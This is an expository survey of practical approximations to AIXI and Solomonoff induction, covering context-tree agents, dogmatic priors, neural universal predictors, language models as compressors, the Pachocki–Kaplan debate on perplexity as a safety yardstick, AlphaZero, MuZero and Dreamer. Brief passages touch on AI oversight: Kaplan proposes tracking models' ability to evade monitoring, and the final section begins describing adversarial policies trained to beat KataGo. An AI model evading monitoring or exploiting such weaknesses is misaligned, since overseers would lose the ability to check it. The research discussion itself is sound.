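The agent's predictions become accurate if trees within the depth limit can describe the environment. The total expected squared error then grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero.

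Earning the best possible reward also requires a stationary environment, where the same recent history always has the same consequences. The environment must be ergodic too, which means roughly that the agent can always return to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. Driving is not ergodic. If both conditions hold, the agent's average reward should approach the best possible, given a long enough life and horizon and enough simulations. Veness and colleagues concede that their argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem they use covers a countable set of hypotheses and their agent's set is uncountable.

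Pac-Man does not meet these conditions. What is around the next corner depends on where the agent is and what it has already eaten, and the agent often cannot determine either from the last 96 bits.

Some simple regularities also need enormous trees. Suppose each bit copies the one 50 places earlier. A program for this rule is very short, but a suffix tree examines bits from the latest backwards, so it must branch on the 49 more recent bits before it reaches the one that matters. That takes 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵. Because each leaf keeps its own counts, the agent would have to learn the same rule separately at each leaf.

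Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 10,000 bits, about a hundred times the longest context in their experiments.

### Later approximations

Most later work has tried to give the agent better hypotheses. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) lists four extensions, from 2012 to 2014, of the tree method and calls the agent Φ-AIXI-CTW the best approximation up to that time.

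Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, built Φ-AIXI-CTW by replacing recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the history. They tested it on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 links. At each step the agent saw whether each person had tested positive, tested negative or not been tested. One observation takes nearly 1,800 bits, far too many for the original trees. The agent could do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine one of five groups, and each intervention and each positive test reduced its reward.

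The researchers supplied 1,489 questions, many of them about infection rates in parts of the network. Using the few that a selection procedure kept, the agent learned to end the epidemic early. When random forests, a standard method, chose from the same set, the agent's reward did not improve and even fell. The learner and planner were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of questions.

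In one experiment, the successful agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although a third cost money and had no effect. None of the 1,489 questions gave it enough information to discover this. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expected better questions to solve the problem, but a person would have to supply them.

Φ-AIXI-CTW also fixes its questions at the start. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection* introduces Dynamic Hedge AIXI, an agent that can receive new questions from an outside process while it runs. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts this agent to settings with several agents and suggests that the outside process could be a human teammate. Both designs rely on an outside source to invent good hypotheses.

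Other researchers have kept to very small worlds. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents software for demonstrating AIXI and its variants in grid mazes. Even with only two types of square, a 6 × 6 grid has 2³⁶ possible layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many to hold in memory. One version therefore gives the agent the layout and leaves it to find only the source of reward, which cuts the hypotheses to 36.

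*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a more theoretical proposal by Susumu Katayama, who kept programs as hypotheses but wrote them in a language in which every program finishes. This avoids the halting problem, but the search still takes a lot of computation.

Kim and Lee tested a practical version of their agent that predicts total future reward directly. It uses context-tree weighting but needs no tree search, so it decides much faster. With limited computing time, it beat MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, three domains that Veness and colleagues had used 15 years earlier. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation.

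### No prior suits every environment

A builder cannot avoid choosing hypotheses by treating all possibilities equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show why. If every continuation of a sequence of bits is equally likely, then half of the continuations match whatever a predictor guesses for the next bit. The same is true for each later bit, whatever the predictor has seen by then. Averaged over all continuations, every method is right exactly half the time, so learning from earlier bits does not improve predictions.

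Learning can work only if some possibilities are more likely than others and the learner's prior roughly matches those likelihoods. AIXI's prior favours short programs, but the choice of universal machine determines which programs are short. One machine can have a one-bit instruction for something that would take a million bits to program on another.

### A prior that forbids exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the wrong universal machine can ruin AIXI completely. They take any computable policy, such as always standing still, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. They then construct a universal machine that gives this environment most of the weight. Every other computable environment still has some weight, so the result is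 a legitimate prior for AIXI.

Suppose the threatening environment has 99% of the weight and an ordinary universal prior has 1%. While AIXI stands still, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If it moves, its expected reward is at most about 1% of the maximum, even if the ordinary prior predicts maximum reward. AIXI therefore stands still as long as it expects more than that from standing still. A longer lifetime does not make moving worthwhile, because the threatened punishment would last just as long.

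Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI keep pulling one lever of a slot machine even when another lever pays more. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The usual defence of universal priors is that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant, the length of the translator program. This defence works well for prediction. With the 1% figure, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one, which adds about five to the bound on Solomonoff induction's total error, however long the sequence is.

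The same seven bits can determine how an agent behaves for its whole lifetime, because an agent, unlike a predictor, sees only the results of the actions it takes. The dogmatic hypothesis's one false prediction is about actions the agent never takes, so the hypothesis never loses weight.

The Legg-Hutter score has the same weakness, because it uses the same kind of weighting. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score almost as low as possible when the score uses an ordinary machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score almost as high as possible with a suitably chosen machine.

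The dogmatic machine is contrived, and an engineer would be unlikely to choose it by accident. But defining what makes a machine natural is difficult. One proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

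An agent can escape a dogmatic prior by exploring even when the prior predicts punishment for it, as MC-AIXI-CTW does through its random actions. Random exploration does little lasting harm in Pac-Man, because the game restarts after a ghost catches the player. Where mistakes are permanent, some of the predicted punishments may be real, and the agent cannot find out which ones without risking them. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, a variant of AIXI with bursts of deliberate exploration, has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

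## Neural networks trained to predict like the ideal

Context-tree weighting is fast because its inventors found a shortcut for summing over trees, but nobody has found one for summing over programs. A neural network doesn't need such a shortcut, because it learns to predict like a mixture of hypotheses by training on sequences the hypotheses produce. If random programs produce the sequences, a perfectly trained network would predict as Solomonoff induction does.

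Real networks have matched the best possible predictor in some cases where researchers can calculate it. But they lack the ideal's guarantee for each individual environment, because a network with almost no extra error on average can still make thousands of errors in a rare environment. The same problem could affect large language models, whose pretraining teaches them to predict the next item in very large amounts of data.

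### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

Training reduces a penalty called log loss. If the network gave probability p to the symbol that came next, the penalty is −log₂ p bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8, so it is large when the network confidently predicts the wrong symbol.

Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of one of two coins, picked at random. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network receives the tosses but not which coin was used. Among the sequences that start with heads, 90% come from the first coin, so the second toss is heads 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The network's average loss on that second toss is 1 bit if it gives heads a probability of 50%, 0.72 bits at 90%, and 0.68 bits at 82%, which is the minimum.

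Bayes' rule also gives 82% after one head, and 89% after two. Nobody has to program the rule into the network. Training pushes the network towards these predictions because any others have a higher average loss.

The same reasoning works for any collection of tasks. As Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, explain, the predictor with the lowest possible log loss is the Bayesian mixture of the tasks:

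$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu(x_{<t})\;\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here ν is a task, such as one of the coins, and ν(x_t | x_<t) is the probability it gives to the next symbol. The weight w_ν(x_<t) starts as the task's share of the training data and rises or falls according to how well the task has predicted the sequence so far. Solomonoff induction follows the same formula, with every program as a task.

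The network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, not the weights of hypotheses) stay fixed while it reads a new sequence. The network adapts only through its internal activity, which is called in-context learning, and it loses what it has learned when the input is gone. Genewein and colleagues call the network an "amortised" Bayesian predictor because training does the heavy computation once and each later prediction needs little.

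Researchers have checked this account on tasks with a known best predictor. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, to predict tosses of biased coins. The networks' predictions matched Bayes' rule, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. In a harder test, the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss was only about a hundredth of a bit higher than the exact algorithm's.

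Those networks performed worse when the changes followed a different pattern from the one in training. The builder still has to choose a prior, but does so by choosing the training data.

This account also explains some limits of prompting. A prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails would prepare a coin predictor for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. But no prompt can prepare the network for a task that had no weight in training. A prompt also usually can't prepare it for an even mixture of two different tasks, because the weight shifts towards one of them as the prompt provides more evidence.

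### Tasks drawn from random programs

One can train a network to approximate Solomonoff induction by choosing each bit of a program with a coin toss, running the program on a universal machine and training the network on the output. Each output then appears with the probability that Solomonoff's prior assigns it, so nobody has to calculate the prior's weights.

Running the programs brings back the halting problem, since some of them never finish. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) therefore limited each program's length, running time and output length in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They proved that the training data approach Solomonoff's prior as these limits and the number of samples grow. A network would approach Solomonoff induction too if it could represent the right predictions and training always found them, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

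Most random programs produce very simple output, so training on them wastes a lot of computation. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that sampling can favour some programs over others without losing universality. The main condition is that every program still has some chance of appearing. In their own programming language, favouring certain sequences of instructions produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

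Favouring some programs has the same effect as choosing a different universal machine. The theorem ensures that every computable pattern has some weight, but the patterns that matter to people may still have very little. Books and computer code have the advantage of being written for human purposes, although they cover only a small part of what programs can produce.

### How close the networks came

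Grau-Moya and colleagues generated the random programs in a tiny language called BrainPhoque. Its seven instructions move along a memory tape, change the current value, jump to another part of the program or print. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

The researchers trained five types of network in three sizes each:

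- a plain recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from symbol to symbol;
- an LSTM, which has a more reliable memory;
- a recurrent network with a stack, which returns the most recently stored item first;
- a recurrent network with a tape that it can move along;
- a Transformer, the type behind modern language models, which can look back at all the earlier symbols directly.

The largest Transformer had only six layers. Each training run used 64 million sequences, and the researchers repeated each run from three random starting points. Larger networks did better on all three kinds of data in the study.

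The clearest test used sequences from random prediction suffix trees up to 24 levels deep. For these sequences, context-tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW, is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came very close. Even on individual sequences, the Transformer's predictions were almost identical to those of context-tree weighting. Plain recurrent networks and recurrent networks with a tape did worst.

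However, this match held only for sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed badly, so the Transformers had not learned a general procedure like context-tree weighting, which works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is how these Transformers represent each symbol's position, since training included no positions past 256.

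The second kind of data came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Each network had to learn all 15 tasks together. The largest Transformer clearly performed best, but the Transformers again failed on longer sequences.

Nobody can calculate the best possible loss on the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on it. If a 20-bit program prints a sequence, the ideal's total loss on that sequence is at most 20 bits. The researchers lowered the bound by removing redundant instructions from the program that generated each sequence. Every type of network had a lower average loss than this bound, although the networks never saw the programs.

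A loss below the ceiling does not show that a network is close to the ideal, because the ideal's loss can be far below the ceiling too. If eight different 20-bit programs print the same sequence, their combined weight is 2^-17, and the ideal's loss is at most 17 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe their ceiling as rather loose.

They also took the networks trained on random programs and tested them on the other two kinds of data. This training made the Transformers slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs benefited most on the suffix trees. The networks therefore learned something general from the random programs.

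### Small errors on average, large errors in rare tasks

Training always leaves some gap between a network and the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved how much damage a small gap can do. They write η for the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence, averaged over all tasks according to their weights in training. They measure error by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. In a task μ with prior weight w, the total error S of a network ρ satisfies:

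$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

(The exact constant is e ln 2/(e − 1), which is about 1.097.)

For a task that makes up about a millionth of the training data (w = 2^-20) and a network with η = 0.01 bits, the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is about 10,500. The bound on the error is about 11,500, compared with only 14 for the exact mixture. Yet the average excess error over all tasks is at most 0.69η, or about 0.007.

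Li and Teng also showed that errors this large can occur. Suppose that the rare task always produces the same sequence, and that the mixture gives its opening a probability of 2^-20. Suppose also that a predictor matches the exact mixture, except that after this opening it gives each symbol a 50% chance for the next 10,485 bits. This change adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, but only in about one sequence in a million, so it raises the average total loss by at most 0.01 bits. In the rare task, where the sequence is completely predictable, each of the 10,485 altered predictions adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,200.

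Solomonoff induction's error bound grows linearly with the length of a task's description, while the extra error of an approximation can double with each additional bit of description. Li and Teng proved that this happens for infinitely many tasks. The weighted average of the extra error, η, stays low because the tasks with large errors have tiny weights.

The theorem does not show that trained networks make such errors in practice. A real network might do well on a rare task because the task resembles common ones. But neither a low training loss nor a good average benchmark score rules out such errors.

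More training data for a rare family of tasks improves the guarantee. Suppose a family makes up a thousandth of the training data and η is 0.01. By Li and Teng's formula, the network's average error on this family can be up to 28 higher than that of the best predictor for the family. If the builder raises the family's share to a tenth and training reaches the same η, the limit falls to about 3. This helps only with tasks the builder knows are important.

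A similar calculation applies to fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. If half the examples come from the original data, the limits on extra error are equally tight for the old and new tasks. Giving the new task a larger share tightens the limit for that task and loosens it for the old one.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for exact Solomonoff induction. Li and Teng's average-case guarantee for such a predictor has a term that grows with 4^c × η, where c is the difference between the machines in bits. With c = 20 and η = 0.01, this term is about 11 billion, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

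Because training data are finite, a network may also give zero probability to an event that never appeared in its examples, and its log loss is then infinite if the event occurs. Squared error stays finite in such cases. Li and Teng proved that the part of the average squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. Their proof covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, so it does not apply to the longer sequences on which the Transformers failed.

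### Language models as compressors

Nobody can calculate the best possible prediction for real text, but compressed file size gives a practical way to compare predictors. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and the compressed file is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total log loss in bits. A symbol with a predicted probability of 1/8 takes up about 3 bits. The receiver restores the file by running the same predictor.

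According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999 that predicting the next character of a text should be the test of AI, because good prediction requires understanding. Hutter later set up a prize for compressing a fixed amount of text from English Wikipedia.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small images and recorded speech. The models had been trained mainly on text, and their weights stayed fixed during the tests. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, as reported by Genewein and colleagues. The last column includes the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the data.

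| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general files) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC (sound) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

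Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although both formats are designed for those purposes. A small Transformer, also trained on text, more than doubled the size of images and speech. Something in the larger models' training helped them find patterns in unfamiliar kinds of data.

Every compressor worked on separate chunks of 2,048 bytes to suit the language models' limited context. This handicaps programs such as gzip, which rely on repetition over longer stretches.

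Including the model's size reverses the result. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the "compressed" text together are 140 times as large as the original. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would compress text better than gzip only on more than about 350 gigabytes of it. The model's size matters for the comparison with Solomonoff induction because a short description of data must include everything needed to reconstruct them.

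Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to beat other compressors even when the compressed size includes the model's weights. They trained Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, or combinations of these. They report that models with up to 20 million weights beat both general and specialised compressors on new data of the kinds used in training.

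Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues report that these small models generally did poorly on kinds of data absent from their training. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data therefore seems to appear between 20 million and about a billion weights. Size may not be the only cause, since the larger models also trained on more varied data.

A sender can avoid transmitting the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained network and update it in the same way after each symbol, so the receiver needs only the training program and the compressed data. Genewein and colleagues cite Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, who found that this method gives much shorter descriptions than sending a trained network. It also allows a fairer comparison with Solomonoff induction, because both then start without having seen any data.

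Neural networks also do well in established competitions. *Llamazip* (2025) reports that the best compressor on the Large Text Compression Benchmark was nncp, a collection of LSTMs and Transformers that predict the next symbol.

### A simplicity objective that training fails to meet

Ordinary pretraining rewards a network for predicting its data well, but does not directly reward it for having a short description. If a builder added the length of the network's description to the loss, training would favour the network that gives the shortest total description of itself and its data, as Occam's razor suggests.

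*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) develops training objectives for Transformers whose best solution, with enough resources, compresses data as well as any computable method could, up to a constant. The paper also presents a version that works with standard training methods and tests it on an algorithmic task.

Although the objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new examples, standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it. AIXItl has a similar problem, since its definition specifies the best short program, but searching for it exhaustively takes far too long. Neural network training avoids this search by making small improvements to one network, but it is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

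This was a single task, and a better training method might succeed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network has found the simplest explanation of its data just because a simple one exists.

### Is pretraining approximate Solomonoff induction?

Genewein and colleagues argue that it is. They describe large pretrained models as perhaps the most practical approximation to Solomonoff induction so far. On their account, varied text, code and mathematics come from a huge range of underlying processes, and a network can predict them all well only by learning something about those processes. They divide a network's loss into three parts:

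- the randomness in the data, which no predictor can remove;
- the cost of not knowing at the start which process produced the data, which Solomonoff induction also pays;
- the difference between Solomonoff induction and the network.

For a fixed set of test data, the first two parts do not change, so any fall in the loss must come from the third. But nobody can calculate Solomonoff induction's loss, so nobody knows how much of the difference remains. Genewein and colleagues believe it is still large and will never disappear.

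Board games provide evidence that networks learn more than surface statistics. A network trained only to predict moves in Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained Transformers on positions from 10 million chess games, along with a strong chess engine's evaluation of each position. The largest Transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles without searching through future moves. It could not have memorised the solutions, because none of the puzzles had appeared in training. It still played worse than the engine it had learned from.

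*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is weak evidence for this view. Any general predictor must pick up statistical patterns, so a system that approximates Solomonoff induction must achieve a low loss, but a system that detects only statistical patterns could achieve one too. For example, the digits of π look random to standard statistical tests, but a short program can generate them, so Solomonoff induction would learn to predict them.

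This objection is correct about ordinary compression scores. The random programs used by Grau-Moya and colleagues are a better test, but many of them print simple patterns that a statistical method could also learn. The title of the 2026 paper also says that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". That does not follow from the objection, because a model could have an ability that a test fails to prove.

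A second objection is that language models do not behave like exact Bayesian predictors. If the order of observations does not matter, a Bayesian predictor's present estimate must equal the average of its possible estimates after one more observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. In the example with two coins, the probability of heads after one head is 82%. Another head would raise it to 89%, and a tail would lower it to 50%. The weighted average of these is 82%. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested language models for this property and found systematic violations.

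Genewein and colleagues reply that their theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, and that the violations measure how far a network is from that. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory harder to test. The theory is also hard to test on unfamiliar tasks, where it guarantees nothing, because nobody knows exactly which tasks internet text contains. When a model does well on a seemingly new task, the training data may have covered it, or the network's structure may have helped it go beyond the data. Genewein and colleagues regard this as an open question.

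Networks also have limited computation for each prediction. A program may need 1,000 steps to produce its next symbol, while a Transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to predict it. The Transformer can sometimes learn a shortcut, and Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a model can also gain steps by writing out its reasoning before it answers.

Even an excellent predictor may act badly. Suppose a network trains on records of experts who know which of two doors hides a pot of gold and always walk to that door. When the network controls an agent that doesn't know where the gold is, it chooses the left door half the time. It then treats that choice as evidence and predicts that the gold is behind the left door, because nobody in its training data ever walked to the wrong one.

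AIXI avoids this mistake because its programs receive actions as inputs rather than predicting them. Ortega has proposed a version of Solomonoff induction that predicts actions as well, but changes its weights only in response to what the world does. Genewein and colleagues note that training a network in this way would require it to act and observe the results, which a fixed collection of text does not allow. Errors also build up over several steps when a system uses its predictions to plan.

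### Prediction quality as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using prediction quality to compare AI models from different developers. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes modern AI as mostly the result of training a compressor on a very large body of data. He recommends perplexity as the measure, which is another way of expressing log loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, which corresponds to a loss of 3 bits.

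Pachocki also proposes using the measure for safety. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results, measured on the company's internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his main figures. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

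Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

These differences look small because the loss is averaged over many predictions, most of which may be easy. Suppose one symbol in a thousand is the crucial step in a piece of work. If a better model raises the probability of that symbol from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the average loss falls by only 0.009 bits. Slightly better predictions of every easy symbol could lower the loss by the same amount, so we cannot tell from the average alone which abilities have improved.

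Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

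oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, numbered 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower capability score, at 137 against 149.

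Independent data support Kaplan on this point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. OpenAI's pretraining loss did not begin to fall faster until almost two years later.

Log loss and the Legg-Hutter score are both useful. Log loss is the right measure of how well a network predicts a given body of data, while the Legg-Hutter score depends on the rewards an agent earns. A model can earn more reward by using the same predictions better. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step helps a model solve problems even though it does not lower the model's perplexity.

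Comparing developers is also difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code, so only the rates of improvement are comparable, not the figures themselves. Models also divide text into units, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 per token, and another divides it into 1,200 tokens with an average loss of 0.8. The second has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 960, compared with 900 for the first, so it predicts the file less well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by converting every model's total loss to a common number of tokens.

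Kaplan also warns that a developer could shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A strict limit on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), where he calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

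## AlphaZero and MuZero: a general training method that yields single-game players

AlphaZero is a method for training a neural network to play a board game by having it play against itself. DeepMind published it in 2017 and used it to produce superhuman players of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. MuZero, its successor from 2019, matched these results without being given the rules, and also learned 57 Atari video games. The method is fairly general, but each network it produces plays only one game.

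AlphaZero plans, as AIXI does, but is not uncertain about its environment, because programmers supply the exact rules. MuZero has to learn how its game works, as AIXI would.

### How self-play improves a network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The estimate replaces the random moves that MC-AIXI-CTW used to judge a position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it in a loop:

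1. Run 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search from the current position. The network suggests which moves to examine and judges the positions they lead to.
2. Play a move, favouring those the search visited most. Continue in this way for both sides until the game ends.
3. Train the network to predict the result of the game, and to give each move a probability equal to its share of the search's visits.
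4. Play more games with the updated network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network improves by learning to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

MuZero uses almost the same search. As He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?*, each simulation follows the move a with the highest value of:

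$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the move's average value in earlier simulations, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is about 1.27 after 400 visits. At that point, an untried move gets a bonus of 5.1 if its probability was 20%, but only 0.025 if its probability was 0.1%. The search therefore spends very little time on moves to which the network gave a low probability.

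In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind Go program, by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using the same settings for all three except for the amount of random exploration, which they adjusted to the number of legal moves. The chess network has an output for each of 4,672 possible moves on an 8 × 8 board, while shogi needs 11,259 on a 9 × 9 board, so the chess network cannot represent a shogi position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong, but this is true only of the training method, not of any single network.

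### What MuZro learns about its game

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third gives action probabilities and an estimate of future reward for any hidden state. These parts let MuZero search ahead without a simulator.

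Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained all three parts together. They ran the model forward for five steps using actions from a recorded game, then adjusted it to match the rewards, search results and estimates of future reward that followed in that game. The model does not have to reproduce the board or the screen, so its hidden state can leave out the colour of a wall if that colour never affects the score.

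In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. It played as well as a program that was given the exact rules when both searched for ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search helped much less, and not at all beyond about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

MuZero is still far less general than AIXI. Its model predicts a single outcome for each action, so it does not represent chance. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method also does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

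### How much experience the training takes

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 60 years would play about 219,000, or one two-hundredth of AlphaZero's chess total. The chess training took only nine hours because 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated games in parallel.

The main version of MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A second version reused old games by searching them again with the latest network. It needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was 7.3 times that of human testers.

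Researchers now often test agents on Atari 100k, which allows 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Many of these agents belong to the Dreamer line, which learns a model of its environment and then practises inside the model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which uses the same settings across very different tasks. DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. It did so within 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one, not counting the time they spent learning the game.

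Newer versions of DreamerV3 use experience more efficiently, though the gains vary. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) reports that on one simulated running task, a version of its system reached most of DreamerV3's best score in 246,000 steps, while DreamerV3 took 698,000. On a task that involves turning an object with a finger, the same version took longer than DreamerV3, at 625,000 steps against 553,000. Standard training runs for such simulated robot tasks are still long. *Optimistic World Models* (2026), which tests another variant of DreamerV3, allows 500,000 steps when the agent receives direct measurements of the robot's body and a million when it receives only images.

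Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on recorded play and then improved its policy entirely inside that model. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, and used a hundredth of the data.

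DreamerV3 still trains a separate network for each environment. Jooyeon Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained a single model of 26 Atari games on about two hours of recorded play from each. Policies trained only inside this model reached a median score of 0.77, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that supplied the recordings. The shared model improved on every game as it grew, whereas enlarging single-game models hurt performance in some games. The expert had learned from hundreds of millions of interactions, so the total experience involved was much more than two hours per game.

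### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

A program that plays well on average may still lose to some opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies during its search, but it could not see the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more games.

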